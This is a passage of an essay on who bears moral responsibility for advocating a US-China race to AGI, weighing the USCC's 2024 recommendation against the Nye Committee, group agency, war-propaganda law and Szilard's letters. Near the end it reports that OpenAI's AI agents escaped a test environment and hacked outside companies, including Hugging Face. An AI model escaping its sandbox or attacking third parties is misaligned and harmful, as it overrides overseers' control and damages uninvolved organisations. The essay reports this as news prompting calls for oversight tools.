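A better check is to ask whether the advocate would reach the same conclusion if he stood to profit from the opposite one. Nobody can test this directly, but there is often some evidence, such as what he said before acquiring the stake, what he has given up for his view, and whether people with the opposite interest agree with him.

If OpenAI made its money by licensing a newspaper archive, it is hard to imagine it telling the government that paying for newspapers would lose the race. Aschenbrenner would probably still call for better security at the laboratories if he had no fund, since he did so before he had one and better security does little to raise the value of a power company. It is harder to judge whether he would still call for a huge expansion of American computing and energy, because his fund was built to profit from that expansion. Judging by his book,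 Helberg would be hostile to Beijing even without a financial interest.

A conclusion that fails the check may still be true, but the audience should ignore the advocate's confidence and look only at the evidence offered. Passing proves little more, because someone with no stake in the conclusion can also be wrong about China.

### The Nye Committee

In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee, chaired by Senator Gerald Nye, to investigate the arms industry. Many Americans had come to believe that arms makers, whom they called "merchants of death", had drawn the country into the First World War. The committee questioned more than 200 witnesses over about two years and could demand company records, so it had much better evidence than anyone now has about AI companies.

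The inquiry proved that arms makers had bribed foreign officials, divided up markets with supposed competitors and lobbied against limits on their trade. An earlier Senate inquiry had exposed William Shearer, a paid advocate of a naval race. American shipbuilders had hired him to attend the Geneva naval conference of 1927, where he campaigned against an agreement. The conference failed, and in 1929 he sued the companies for more than $250,000 in fees he said they still owed him. But the British and American governments had their own reasons for disagreeing about cruisers, so his claim to have earned the money is weak evidence that he made the conference fail.

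The Nye Committee did not prove that arms makers or bankers caused the United States to enter the First World War in 1917, and its members wrote in their 1936 report that the evidence did not show that munitions makers alone had started wars. They still objected to leaving companies with a financial interest free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". The same standard is sensible for AI companies, because it lets us condemn paying to spread fear without claiming that the payment explains everything governments do.

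Much of the public took away the simpler story. The hearings helped build support for the Neutrality Act of 1935, which required an embargo on arms to all sides in a foreign war, including the victim of an attack. Nye had good evidence that arms makers profited from fear, but Americans couldn't use it to judge whether they should be afraid of Hitler.

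## Responsibility inside commissions and think tanks

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had 12 members and 19 staff, and it heard 59 expert witnesses. Anyone trying to find out which of them was responsible for the AGI recommendation might have failed. A commissioner could say that the staff should have checked the text, and the staff could reply that commissioners decide what to recommend.

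In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980), Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. He called this "the problem of many hands." He preferred to ask what each person contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that lets off subordinates who knew better. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, because that treats the member who pushed a proposal like the one who argued against it.

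### How a group can adopt a view that few members hold

Asking about each person separately can still miss the organisation's own responsibility. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, because their judgements can differ from those of their members. Suppose a three-member commission agrees to recommend a crash programme only if it accepts two premises: that China is racing to AGI, and that an American crash programme would make the United States safer.

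| | China is racing | A crash programme would help | Recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on each premise and derive the recommendation from the results, they recommend the programme, although only Adams believes the whole argument for it. If they vote directly on the recommendation, they reject it by two to one, even though a majority accepts each premise. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can always avoid such contradictions.

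After a vote on the premises, Brown and Clark could both truthfully say they thought the programme was a bad idea. List and Pettit would therefore hold the commission itself responsible, as well as any members who were at fault. They set three conditions: the group faced a significant choice, it could understand the options and get evidence about them, and it controlled which one it took. A commission can't feel guilty, but Congress can demand an explanation from it, change its procedures or cut its budget. The commission also remains answerable after its members have left.

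A group can agree on a recommendation without agreeing on any reason for it. Suppose Adams supports the programme because she thinks China is racing, Brown because he expects AGI to help the economy, and Clark because she wants the government, rather than companies, to control AGI. If they voted on the reasons separately, each reason would lose two to one, yet the recommendation would pass unanimously.

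### Where the AGI recommendation came from

By law, the party leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of the 12 commissioners, for terms of about two years. Each commissioner has one vote.

The idea for the AGI programme apparently came from Michael Kuiken, who had worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years. In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said that "when I put this idea on the table", he told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them. According to The Washington Times, he said at a hearing on the report that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first.

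Unlike Jacob Helberg's claim that China was racing, this argument would apply even if China had barely started. Its weakness is that no evidence about China could count against it. Even if the agencies found no Chinese AGI programme, on this argument the United States should still hurry in case they had missed one. So two of the commissioners who defended the recommendation in public gave different grounds for it, and it isn't clear which, if either, persuaded the other ten.

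It is also unclear who wrote the text. Dean Ball, who later helped to draft the White House's Action Plan, thought it read "like an insertion". His *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, published in Hyperdimensional, notes that the style did not match the rest of the report and lists questions the commissioners had not addressed, such as who would lead the programme, whether the top AI companies would have to merge, and whether their foreign employees could work on it. Ball guessed that some of the authors had included the idea to test the public's reaction. Kuiken's account makes that less likely, since he seems to have wanted the programme, but it is compatible with a late addition that the staff had not researched.

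The wording also suggests haste. Ball, The Washington Times and MeriTalk all quoted the word "usurp", so someone probably changed it to "surpass" after publication.

The unanimous vote covered the whole report, so it doesn't show that every member wanted the AGI recommendation. But the members seem to have deliberately put it first on their list of the ten most important recommendations. The list doesn't simply follow the order of the chapters, since the biotechnology recommendation comes right after the AGI one in its chapter but is fifth on the list. So none of the members can easily claim to have overlooked the AGI recommendation.

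No member of the Commission seems to have dissented from the AGI text or written separately about it. The web page for USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) has opening statements by the chairman and vice chair but no separate views from other members. More evidence may exist, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers the Commission and generally lets the public ask to see an advisory body's minutes, working papers and drafts. Those records might show who wrote the AGI text and whether anyone objected.

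### The hearings behind it

Helberg and Michael Wessel co-chaired the 1 February 2024 hearing that the commissioners cited for their technology chapter. Its three panels covered Chinese information technology in American networks, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and China's commercial progress. None was about AGI. Five of the nine witnesses came from think tanks: two from CSET, two from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security. None of the nine worked for a company trying to build AGI.

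Helberg already had a firm view. At the hearing he said that "parity means the West is losing" and that "tech dominance should be our north star", according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *China Commission Says Western Support Has Advanced CCP Goals*. A co-chair may have opinions, but one who already thinks dominance is the goal has less reason to ask a witness whether China is racing.

The other five hearings that year were on consumer products, military strategy, the Middle East, trade and investment, and stockpiling. The commissioners also received briefings, some classified. Their letter to Congress names some of the subjects, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI.

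The Commission had heard from sceptics before. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford and a listed witness in USCC's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), testified that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. His testimony was five years old by 2024 and did not settle what Beijing wanted after ChatGPT, but the commissioners knew how to find people who would question the idea of a race.

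### The 2021 commission and the think tanks

Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a stronger claim to be doing what Congress had asked, because the law that created it told its 15 members to consider how the United States could keep a technological advantage in AI. It also explained its recommendations much better. Its final report includes detailed "blueprints for action", so critics can find the step they think is wrong. But the commission was slower to open its meetings to the public. In June 2020 a federal judge had to rule, in a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that the law on open meetings applied to it.

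Think tank papers are usually signed, so it is easier to say who is responsible for a false sentence than for the choice of subjects. CSET, which opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, describes its work in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) as "data-driven analysis on the security implications of emerging technologies". Suppose the directors of such a centre commissioned ten accurate papers on Chinese military AI and none on whether Beijing wanted AGI. Readers would get a distorted picture even though every sentence was true. The directors would be at fault, as would any funders who had insisted on those subjects, but the researchers would not. CSET itself did better, since William Hannas and his colleagues studied both China's research towards AGI and Chinese scientists' doubts about language models.

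Institutions also lend each other authority. *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025), from Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), supported one of its proposals by citing his commission's final report and an earlier SCSP report. A hurried reader might count three independent sources. The proposal, for regular comparisons of American and rival technology, was sensible, and the USCC might have learned more about China from them.

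People also move between these institutions. Ngor Luong testified for CSET at the February 2024 hearing, and USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists her among its staff. Luong is hardly to blame for repeating her employer's definition of AGI in the glossary of her 2026 paper, but the commissioners' muddled sentence was still being repeated after the terms of some who approved it had ended.

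### What official standing changes

We can ask more of a commission than of an essayist. The statute reproduced in USCC's *Charter* allows the Commission to obtain information directly from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and requires all its members to hold security clearances. Aschenbrenner had no such access when he wrote about China. Kuiken's advice not to rely on the intelligence agencies was reasonable if he meant that they might be late, but asking them what they knew was one of the few things the Commission could do that an essayist couldn't.

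Congress also gave the Commission a duty to explain itself, requiring by statute "a full analysis, along with conclusions and recommendations", on the security implications of trade, finance and technology transfers. The AGI recommendation came with no analysis, although its source gave legislators more reason to trust it. Even Ball, who disliked the recommendation, considered the Commission well respected in Washington.

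The members had a staff of only 19 for a report that also covers toy safety, Hong Kong and the Middle East, and no staff member's job title mentions technology. This reasonably excuses the members for knowing less about AI than OpenAI does, but not for failing to give reasons.

### "We were asked to find threats"

The members could also argue that finding threats is their job. Congress told them to study the national security implications of economic ties with China, and their assigned subjects include Chinese weapons, cyber operations and unsafe products. In USCC's *Taylor Budowich Appointed to U.S.-China Commission*, the current leaders, Randall Schriver and Kuiken, similarly said the Commission would "shine a light" on the risks posed by China.

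The legal philosopher David Luban examined a similar defence in "The Adversary System Excuse" (1983). A lawyer who argues only one side can say that someone else will argue the other and a judge will decide between them. Luban thought this excuse was only as good as the system behind it, so the lawyer can't rely on it if nobody argues the other side.

Congress has researchers and committees that can question the USCC's findings, but no commission tasked with arguing that China is less dangerous than it looks. Even American prosecutors have had to give the defence important evidence that favours the accused since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). The commissioners partly met this standard by writing in their chapter that the United States led in AI models and computing power, but they left this out of the recommendation, where it mattered most. Responsible Statecraft's *Key US report on US-China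 ties hypes threat from Beijing* (2021) had made a similar complaint, arguing that the conclusions of the USCC's report that year buried its more nuanced findings.

The defence works better for a warning than for a remedy. We expect a fire inspector to look for fire risks and forgive him if he reports too many. But if he tells the owner to demolish the building, his job doesn't excuse him from showing that demolition is safer than repair. The USCC's mandate can likewise excuse some exaggeration of what China might do, but not recommending a race without considering its dangers. When Axios asked how the commissioners had considered the risk of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. He added that there were risks along the way and "we're gonna have to confront those issues". An official adviser should have confronted them before recommending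 a race.

### What a member who disagreed could have done

A commissioner with doubts had several options short of resigning. She could have asked her colleagues to give a paragraph of reasons for the AGI item, add a safety condition or vote on the item separately. If they refused, she could have voted for the report and published her own view of that item. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, set a precedent in 2002 when he cast the only vote against the Commission's first report and wrote a dissent. He warned that the report would add to American paranoia about China.

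Dissent often fails to change the decision. In an October 2002 report, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in the same report, writing that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. The public version largely left out the dissent, and the United States invaded Iraq the following March. But members of Congress could have read the dissent, and the bureau does not share the blame for the other agencies' judgement.

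Commissioners who stay silent can mislead readers, who treat a unanimous vote as evidence. Suppose a commission votes 12–0 for an AGI programme. Before the vote, a senator thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the programme was a good idea, and that any commissioner who studied the question independently had a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If all 12 studied it, the senator's estimate should rise to 98 per cent. If two studied it and the other ten went along with them, it should rise only to 49 per cent, but the senator can't tell from the vote which happened.

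Commissioners have to trust each other on many subjects, and a member who left the details of toy safety to a colleague would have done nothing wrong. That deference is harder to excuse for the commission's top recommendation. Kuiken, who proposed the programme, and Helberg, because of what he told the press, bear more responsibility than a member who merely went along. But each of the others voted for the proposal and should be able to say what they did to check that it was wise.

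Staff and think tank researchers have less freedom than commissioners. An analyst at the Commission can write a critical memo or ask the members for their evidence, but she has no vote and can't publish a dissent in their report. A think tank researcher can say in her paper what it leaves out, propose the missing subject to her director, or publish elsewhere. Either might lose her job by going further. A commissioner mostly risks a part-time appointment, so we can expect more courage from him.

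## The ban on war propaganda as a standard for blame

International law has had a rule against propaganda for war since the 1940s, and a critic who calls a race advocate a warmonger is in effect appealing to it. The rule covers none of the advocates' best-known texts. But lawyers and judges have had to work out when words are wrong regardless of their consequences, and some of their answers are useful for judging moral blame.

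### The resolution and the treaty

*Measures to be taken against propaganda* (1947), better known as UN General Assembly Resolution 110 (II), condemned all propaganda "either designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Soviet Union had proposed a harsher text that accused the United States, Greece and Turkey by name and called for criminal penalties. The version that passed accused no country and asked governments only to promote friendly relations and spread information about people's desire for peace. The United States, the Soviet Union and China, then represented by the Nationalist government, all voted for it in the First Committee's roll call. Like most Assembly resolutions, it isn't legally binding.

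The binding rule is Article 20(1) of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." The treaty defines neither "propaganda" nor "war". *General Comment 11* (1983), issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, limits the ban to propaganda that threatens to cause or causes aggression or another breach of the peace in violation of the UN Charter. It adds that the ban does not cover advocacy of "the sovereign right of self-defence".

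Neither the United States nor China has fully accepted the ban. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it made a reservation that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech protected by its Constitution. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The Covenant still applies in Hong Kong and Macau, and in its 2011 report on Macau, China cited a law there against incitement to war.

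### How the ban became vague and stayed weak

The fullest study of the ban is Michael Kearney's *The Prohibition of Propaganda for War in International Law* (2007). *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards* (Aswad 2023) summarises his account of the drafting, which lasted from 1947 to 1961. The Soviet Union and its allies pushed for the ban, mostly with the Western press in mind, though they also argued that unlimited free speech could protect Nazi doctrines. Western governments feared that the Soviets wanted a human rights treaty that would license censorship. Lebanon's delegate shared this worry and argued that only the greatest possible freedom of expression could counter propaganda by states. Several proposals to use the word "incitement" failed. The final vote was 53 to 21, with nine abstentions, and the United States voted against.

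Governments then largely forgot about the ban. Kearney (2005), in *The Prohibition of Propaganda for War in the International Covenant*, called it "grossly neglected" by states and legal writers. In his book two years later, he found that the Human Rights Committee had never rebuked a state for engaging in war propaganda. Aswad examined the Committee's reviews of more than 130 state reports between 2011 and 2022 and found little improvement. The Committee mostly used its comments on the ban to urge European countries to drop their reservations. When it reviewed Russia in late 2022, nine months after the invasion of Ukraine, it didn't mention Russian war propaganda.

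Kearney proposed making "direct and public incitement to aggression" a crime that the International Criminal Court could try. The court's member states have not adopted the idea.

### Streicher and Fritzsche at Nuremberg

Two propagandists were among the defendants at Nuremberg. Julius Streicher published *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper whose circulation reached 600,000 in 1935. Hans Fritzsche headed the radio division of the German propaganda ministry and broadcast his own commentaries. Prosecutors charged both men with taking part in a common plan to commit crimes including aggressive war (count one) and with crimes against humanity (count four). They also charged Fritzsche with war crimes (count three).

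The International Military Tribunal acquitted Streicher on count one because he had never belonged to Hitler's inner circle and the judges saw no proof that he knew of the policies that led to war. They convicted him on count four because he had called for the extermination of the Jews, in 23 articles between 1938 and 1941, and kept inciting murder while the Nazis were killing Jews in the East. He was hanged in October 1946.

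The tribunal acquitted Fritzsche on all three counts, over the dissent of the Soviet judge. The other judges thought he was too junior to have shaped the propaganda campaigns, and they would not hold that he had intended his broadcasts to incite atrocities. He had spread false news, but the prosecution had not proved that he knew it was false. For example, he had denied that any German submarine was near the British liner *Athenia* when it sank in 1939. One had torpedoed it, but Fritzsche got his information from the German navy and had no reason to doubt it. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, a German denazification court later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

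The tribunal therefore convicted neither propagandist of promoting a war. Streicher's crime was inciting murder.

### Building is not attacking

The law and these cases suggest five questions about a text: what it calls for, what its author intended, how likely it is to cause harm, whether it is false, and who is speaking. The answer to the first question is enough to place the USCC's recommendation, *Situational Awareness* and Alexandr Wang's advertisement about the "AI war" outside the ban.

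In 1974 the General Assembly defined aggression as the use of armed force against another state, such as invasion or blockade. The USCC asked Congress for contracts and purchasing priority, and Aschenbrenner wanted computing clusters and better security at the laboratories. Wang did use the word "war". But in *International Legal Responses to “Propaganda for War” in Modern Warfare*, Richter (2024) thinks the ban probably doesn't cover even propaganda for an "information war", though it probably does cover calls for "cyber aggression". By that reasoning, Wang could call a contest over technology a war without breaching the ban, but he could not urge the president to attack Chinese laboratories' computers.

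The Commission took the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon, as its model. But when the tribunal judged Albert Speer, who ran Germany's arms production, it held that this work was neither planning nor waging aggressive war (the Mazal Library reproduces its findings). Speer had taken over after the wars began, and the judges thought his factories had helped the war effort in the way that other productive enterprises do. They convicted him on other counts, for his use of forced labour. Asking a country at peace to build AGI is much further from aggression than running arms production for Germany's wars.

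The advocates therefore don't need the exemption for self-defence, and it would not help them much. The Charter permits force in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and a feared Chinese lead is not an armed attack, whatever the moral case for building AGI before an authoritarian rival does.

Some proposals for preventing a race come closer to breaching the ban than calls for a race do. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". If the data centre belonged to a country that had not agreed to the halt, the strike would probably be unlawful without UN Security Council approval. The sabotage that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang described in "Superintelligence Strategy" raises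 a similar problem, although they wanted the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

Kearney asked whether the ban covers only direct incitement to war, or also propaganda that prepares for a future war or prevents the peaceful settlement of disputes. On the wider reading, a critic could accuse Aschenbrenner of making a settlement harder by calling a safety treaty fanciful. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, considers this reading too broad because every state presents its own war efforts favourably. Richter finds that argument weak, since a state can boast about its army without ruling out peace. But the wider reading would have to exempt honest doubts about whether a treaty could work, because otherwise nobody could safely oppose a bad one.

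### Intent, likelihood, falsity and position

Nothing suggests that the commissioners, Aschenbrenner or Wang wanted a war with China. They wanted the United States to win without one, so none of them is to blame under a test of intent.

A test of likelihood does too. Aswad argues that, to leave room for free speech, Article 20(1) should cover only the intentional spreading of information that is likely to lead to imminent war. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that Congress would adopt the USCC's programme, a 50 per cent chance that China would then respond with its own, and a 5 per cent chance that the two programmes would lead to war. The chance of the recommendation leading to war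 in this way would have been one in 400, which is too low to count as likely.

The circumstances matter as well as the words. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but might deserve punishment for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Wang addressed his advertisement to a president who had just taken office and faced no military crisis with China. The same sentence would be far more dangerous on the morning after China began a blockade of Taiwan.

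People usually take propaganda to involve falsehood, though the ban does not strictly require it. Richter quotes Manfred Nowak, a leading commentator on the Covenant, who thought propaganda consisted above all of "incorrect or exaggerated allegations of fact". Wang's one sentence contains almost no claims that can be checked. Aschenbrenner's forecasts may prove wrong, but he gave his reasons for them. The Commission's recommendation contains no claim about China's AGI plans, but Jacob Helberg made one when he told Reuters that China was racing.

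Helberg's statement fits another standard better. In 2017 four international monitors of free expression declared that state actors should not make statements showing "a reckless disregard for verifiable information". As a commissioner, Helberg could easily have checked his claim. He might have Fritzsche's excuse about the *Athenia*, that an apparently reliable official source misled him, but he has not publicly named such a source.

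The speaker's position counts most against the USCC. The EU imposed sanctions in 2014 on Dmitry Kiselyov, a Russian television host, for propaganda supporting the deployment of Russian forces in Ukraine. An EU court rejected his challenge in 2017, partly because he had used his power as head of a state news agency, a post to which President Putin had appointed him by decree. Like Kiselyov, and unlike Aschenbrenner and Wang, the USCC speaks with a government's authority, though it only advises and has no television network.

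### Incitement when nothing follows

The most useful idea for moral blame, that urging others to commit a crime can be wrong even if nobody does so, is older than the ban. In *R v Higgins* (1801), an English court held that a man had committed a crime by urging a servant to steal from his master, although nobody alleged that the servant had stolen anything. In *R v Most* (1881), another English court upheld the conviction of a German anarchist in London whose newspaper had published an article celebrating the assassination of the Russian tsar and encouraging readers to kill other rulers. He had addressed no one in particular, and the prosecution did not have to show that any reader had acted on the article.

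International law treats incitement to genocide the same way. The Genocide Convention of 1948 made direct and public incitement a separate crime, and in 1998, in the *Akayesu* case, the tribunal for Rwanda held that it is punishable even when it fails. Streicher's conviction is a weaker precedent because the judges asserted that his writing had caused thousands of Germans to follow the policy of persecution, though they did not trace any killing to a particular article.

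A critic who relies on incitement only has to show that the commissioners seriously tried to get Congress to do something wrong. This avoids most of the difficulties about causation, because she doesn't have to show that Congress followed the USCC's advice, which it did not, or that the advice made a difference when so many other people were giving it.

A critic who accuses advocates of incitement still has to show that racing was wrong. In the theft case, everyone in court agreed that theft was wrong, whereas advocates and critics disagree about whether the United States should race. Treating advocacy as incitement therefore avoids the dispute about causes but not the one about justification.

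Another difference is that Higgins wanted the theft, while the commissioners didn't want a war or an accident. A closer comparison is a passenger who urges a driver to race another car through a town. Even if the driver hits nobody, the passenger has wronged the people on the pavement by asking the driver to put them at risk. He may be justified if he is bleeding to death and the hospital is across town. If he only has a pain, and hasn't asked the doctor in the back seat what it might be, he can't count on that justification. The Commission could consult intelligence agencies, but it never showed that the risk was worth taking.

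### Designed or likely

Resolution 110 condemns propaganda that is either designed or likely to provoke a threat to the peace. A moral standard can treat intent and likely effect as separate grounds for blame. Under the test of intent, an executive who tried to start an arms race to win orders would be to blame even if everyone ignored him. The test of likely effect also applies to an author who sincerely wants peace but writes recklessly.

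The General Assembly's test can condemn an author for describing a rival truthfully, which is not wrong. An accurate report on Chinese missiles might be very likely to alarm Congress, and so might Kyle Chan's testimony about Chinese chips. The test needs two limits that the General Assembly did not include. The author must have been able to foresee the effect, and must have had a less dangerous way to tell the audience the same thing. The missile analyst may have no such alternative, but Wang could have written "race" or "competition" and asked for the same policies.

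In another respect, "likely" is too lenient a standard. With the invented figures above, the Commission's recommendation carried a one in 400 chance of war between two nuclear powers. That is a large risk, and the few lines proposing the recommendation did not mention it. An engineer who accepted a one in 400 chance that a dam would burst above a city could not defend himself by saying that a flood was unlikely.

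### Objections to borrowing from the ban

The first worry is that such a standard would discourage people from talking about real threats. Churchill's opponents called him a warmonger in the 1930s, and an analyst who finds good evidence of a Chinese AGI programme might keep quiet to avoid the same label. Moral criticism, unlike a law, sends nobody to prison, but that only partly answers the worry, because a junior researcher can still lose a job over it. A better answer is that the standard, with its two limits, gives no grounds for blaming anyone for reporting evidence. It may discourage people from proposing crash programmes without giving reasons, which would be a benefit.

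Governments have also used the charge of warmongering against their critics. In 1950 and 1951, Richter writes, eight socialist countries from Albania to Mongolia passed laws "On the Protection of Peace". Officials used them mainly to keep out Western criticism and to punish dissidents as followers of bloodthirsty militarists. Russia criminalises public calls for aggressive war, yet since 2022 its courts have imprisoned people for criticising the invasion of Ukraine. Democracies can stretch the charge too. In 2022 the EU's General Court cited Article 20(1), to which several EU members had made reservations, when it upheld a ban on the Russian broadcaster RT. Aswad thinks the court misused the article by ignoring the Covenant's protections for free speech.

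This is a good reason to keep the standard out of criminal law, and to distrust anyone who applies it only to opponents. If Beijing used it against the USCC, it would also have to apply it to Gao Wen's article in the *People's Daily* on AI and great power rivalry, which falls outside the ban for the same reason as the American texts. Raising the subject could also backfire on Beijing. The UN General Assembly's *Condemnation of propaganda against peace* (1950) defines such propaganda to include measures that isolate a people from the outside world by stopping the media from reporting international events. China's blocking of foreign news sites is closer to that than anything in the Commission's report.

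The last objection is that the comparison is grotesque. Streicher called Jews a germ and demanded their annihilation, whereas Aschenbrenner published charts of computing power and warned that his own side might abuse its victory. A lawyer could reply that incitement covers crimes of very different gravity, and that comparing Higgins with Streicher doesn't equate petty theft with genocide. That reply works in court, but newspaper readers would notice only the insult. Calling Aschenbrenner a war propagandist would be an exaggerated allegation of the kind Nowak had in mind.

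### What survives of the analogy

The analogy to war propaganda fails as an accusation, and critics should drop the label. They can keep the principle that urging others to take an unjustified risk may be wrong, even if no one listens and the speaker doesn't want the harm.

By that standard, the Commission did wrong in November 2024 when it asked Congress to take a grave risk that the Commission had not examined. It is still to blame even though Congress did not fund the programme. Aschenbrenner also urged more than he could justify, but he told his readers enough to judge the risk for themselves. Wang's fault was smaller, because he only used the word "war" in a message to the commander-in-chief when a milder word would have done.

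## What advocates owe after the fact

Whether Leopold Aschenbrenner deserves blame for *Situational Awareness* depends on what he knew and wrote in 2024, which he can't change now. But he can still answer questions about the essay, correct it or help undo its effects. The commissioners who voted for the AGI recommendation can do the same.

Suppose a man tells everyone on his street that a new neighbour is a burglar. If the neighbour asks why, the man owes him an answer even if the accusation is true. If it is false, he should also tell everyone who heard it that he was wrong. And if people have stopped speaking to the neighbour, the man should help repair the damage, perhaps by inviting them round to meet him. He may owe that help even if he was not to blame because a police officer had misled him.

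### Duties that do not depend on blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of such duties in "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006) and *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example was clothing from sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt breaks no law, but her purchase helps sustain a system in which people work in dangerous factories. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, whether or not they are to blame. She called this the social connection model.

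An AI race would resemble this system because its risks would come from thousands of speeches, investments and votes. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on "AI 2027" might share the duty, although they recommended nothing. For Young, the weight of each person's duty depends on how much power they have over the system, how much they gain from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have the most power because they run companies that set the pace.

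One objection to Young's model is that it lets blameworthy people off lightly. A commissioner who made a reckless recommendation could join an AI safety committee and never mention the recommendation again. Young replied that her model supplements ordinary blame rather than replacing it, so a factory owner who breaks the law should still answer for it. She wanted to use blame sparingly because accused people tend to defend themselves, and because blaming a few can make everyone else feel absolved.

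That reply deals with the commissioner, but not with someone who ignores the shared duty itself. Young thought we could criticise such people without blaming them. In her foreword to the 2011 book, Martha Nussbaum objected that a duty to act in the future soon becomes a past failure if it isn't met, so on Young's view people who never act would never be blamed. Nussbaum seems right. An advocate who was blameless in 2024 but learned in 2025 that his claim about China was false is to blame if he didn't correct it.

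In *Moral Repair* (2006), Margaret Urban Walker argues that wrongdoing damages people's trust that others share their standards and will keep to them. To repair it, the wrongdoer has to accept responsibility, acknowledge the harm and try to make amends. Somebody also has to reaffirm the standard, and the community may have to do so if the wrongdoer won't. The USCC's current members could therefore say that a recommendation as grave as the one in 2024 should have come with reasons, even if they did not vote for it. Leaving the recommendation out of later reports does not reaffirm that standard.

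### Szilard's letter and petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, is the best-known example of an advocate who tried to correct course. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. In it, they warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, so the fear was reasonable. They also kept their requests modest, asking for a permanent contact between the government and the physicists, help securing uranium, and more money for experiments.

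In 1942, the year the Manhattan Project got under way, Germany decided not to attempt a full bomb programme. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, pairs Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND during the missile gap, and argues that both men joined a sprint based on a mistake. He advises people who think they are in a race over AGI to check that they are, to be wary when officials emphasise secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts too easily. In a 2022 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he and Christian Ruhl accepted that some sprints are justified but called for "a vigorous accumulation of intelligence" about the rival. An advocate has to keep checking a warning after publishing it, because one that was reasonable in 1939 could be out of date by 1942.

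In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, soon left the project because his reason for joining was gone. Hardly anyone followed him. Szilard stayed, but in the spring of 1945 he again asked Einstein for a letter to Roosevelt, this time to try to warn the president that using the bomb could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Roosevelt died before reading the letter.

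That July, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that they had feared a nuclear attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

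Szilard told the government that the reason he had given in the 1939 letter no longer applied, and after the war he campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy and for arms control. He did not need to apologise for the letter to do this. Einstein was harder on himself, telling the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though he added that the danger of a German bomb had been some justification. He could regret the letter because of what followed even if he was right to sign it given what he knew at the time.

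The correction came too late to have much effect, because by 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion and generals and politicians controlled it. Advocates of an AI race are in a better position to correct themselves, since Congress has not funded the AGI programme that the USCC recommended.

### The July 2026 letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was for Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. According to Nolan (2026), in *More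 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Amodei signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

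This is close to what Young had in mind. The signatories belonged to a group that could act together, and none of them had to admit wrongdoing first. But longtime promoters of a race could sign alongside people who had always opposed one, and Congress could not learn from the signatures whether the earlier claims about China were sound.

### Amodei's change of mind

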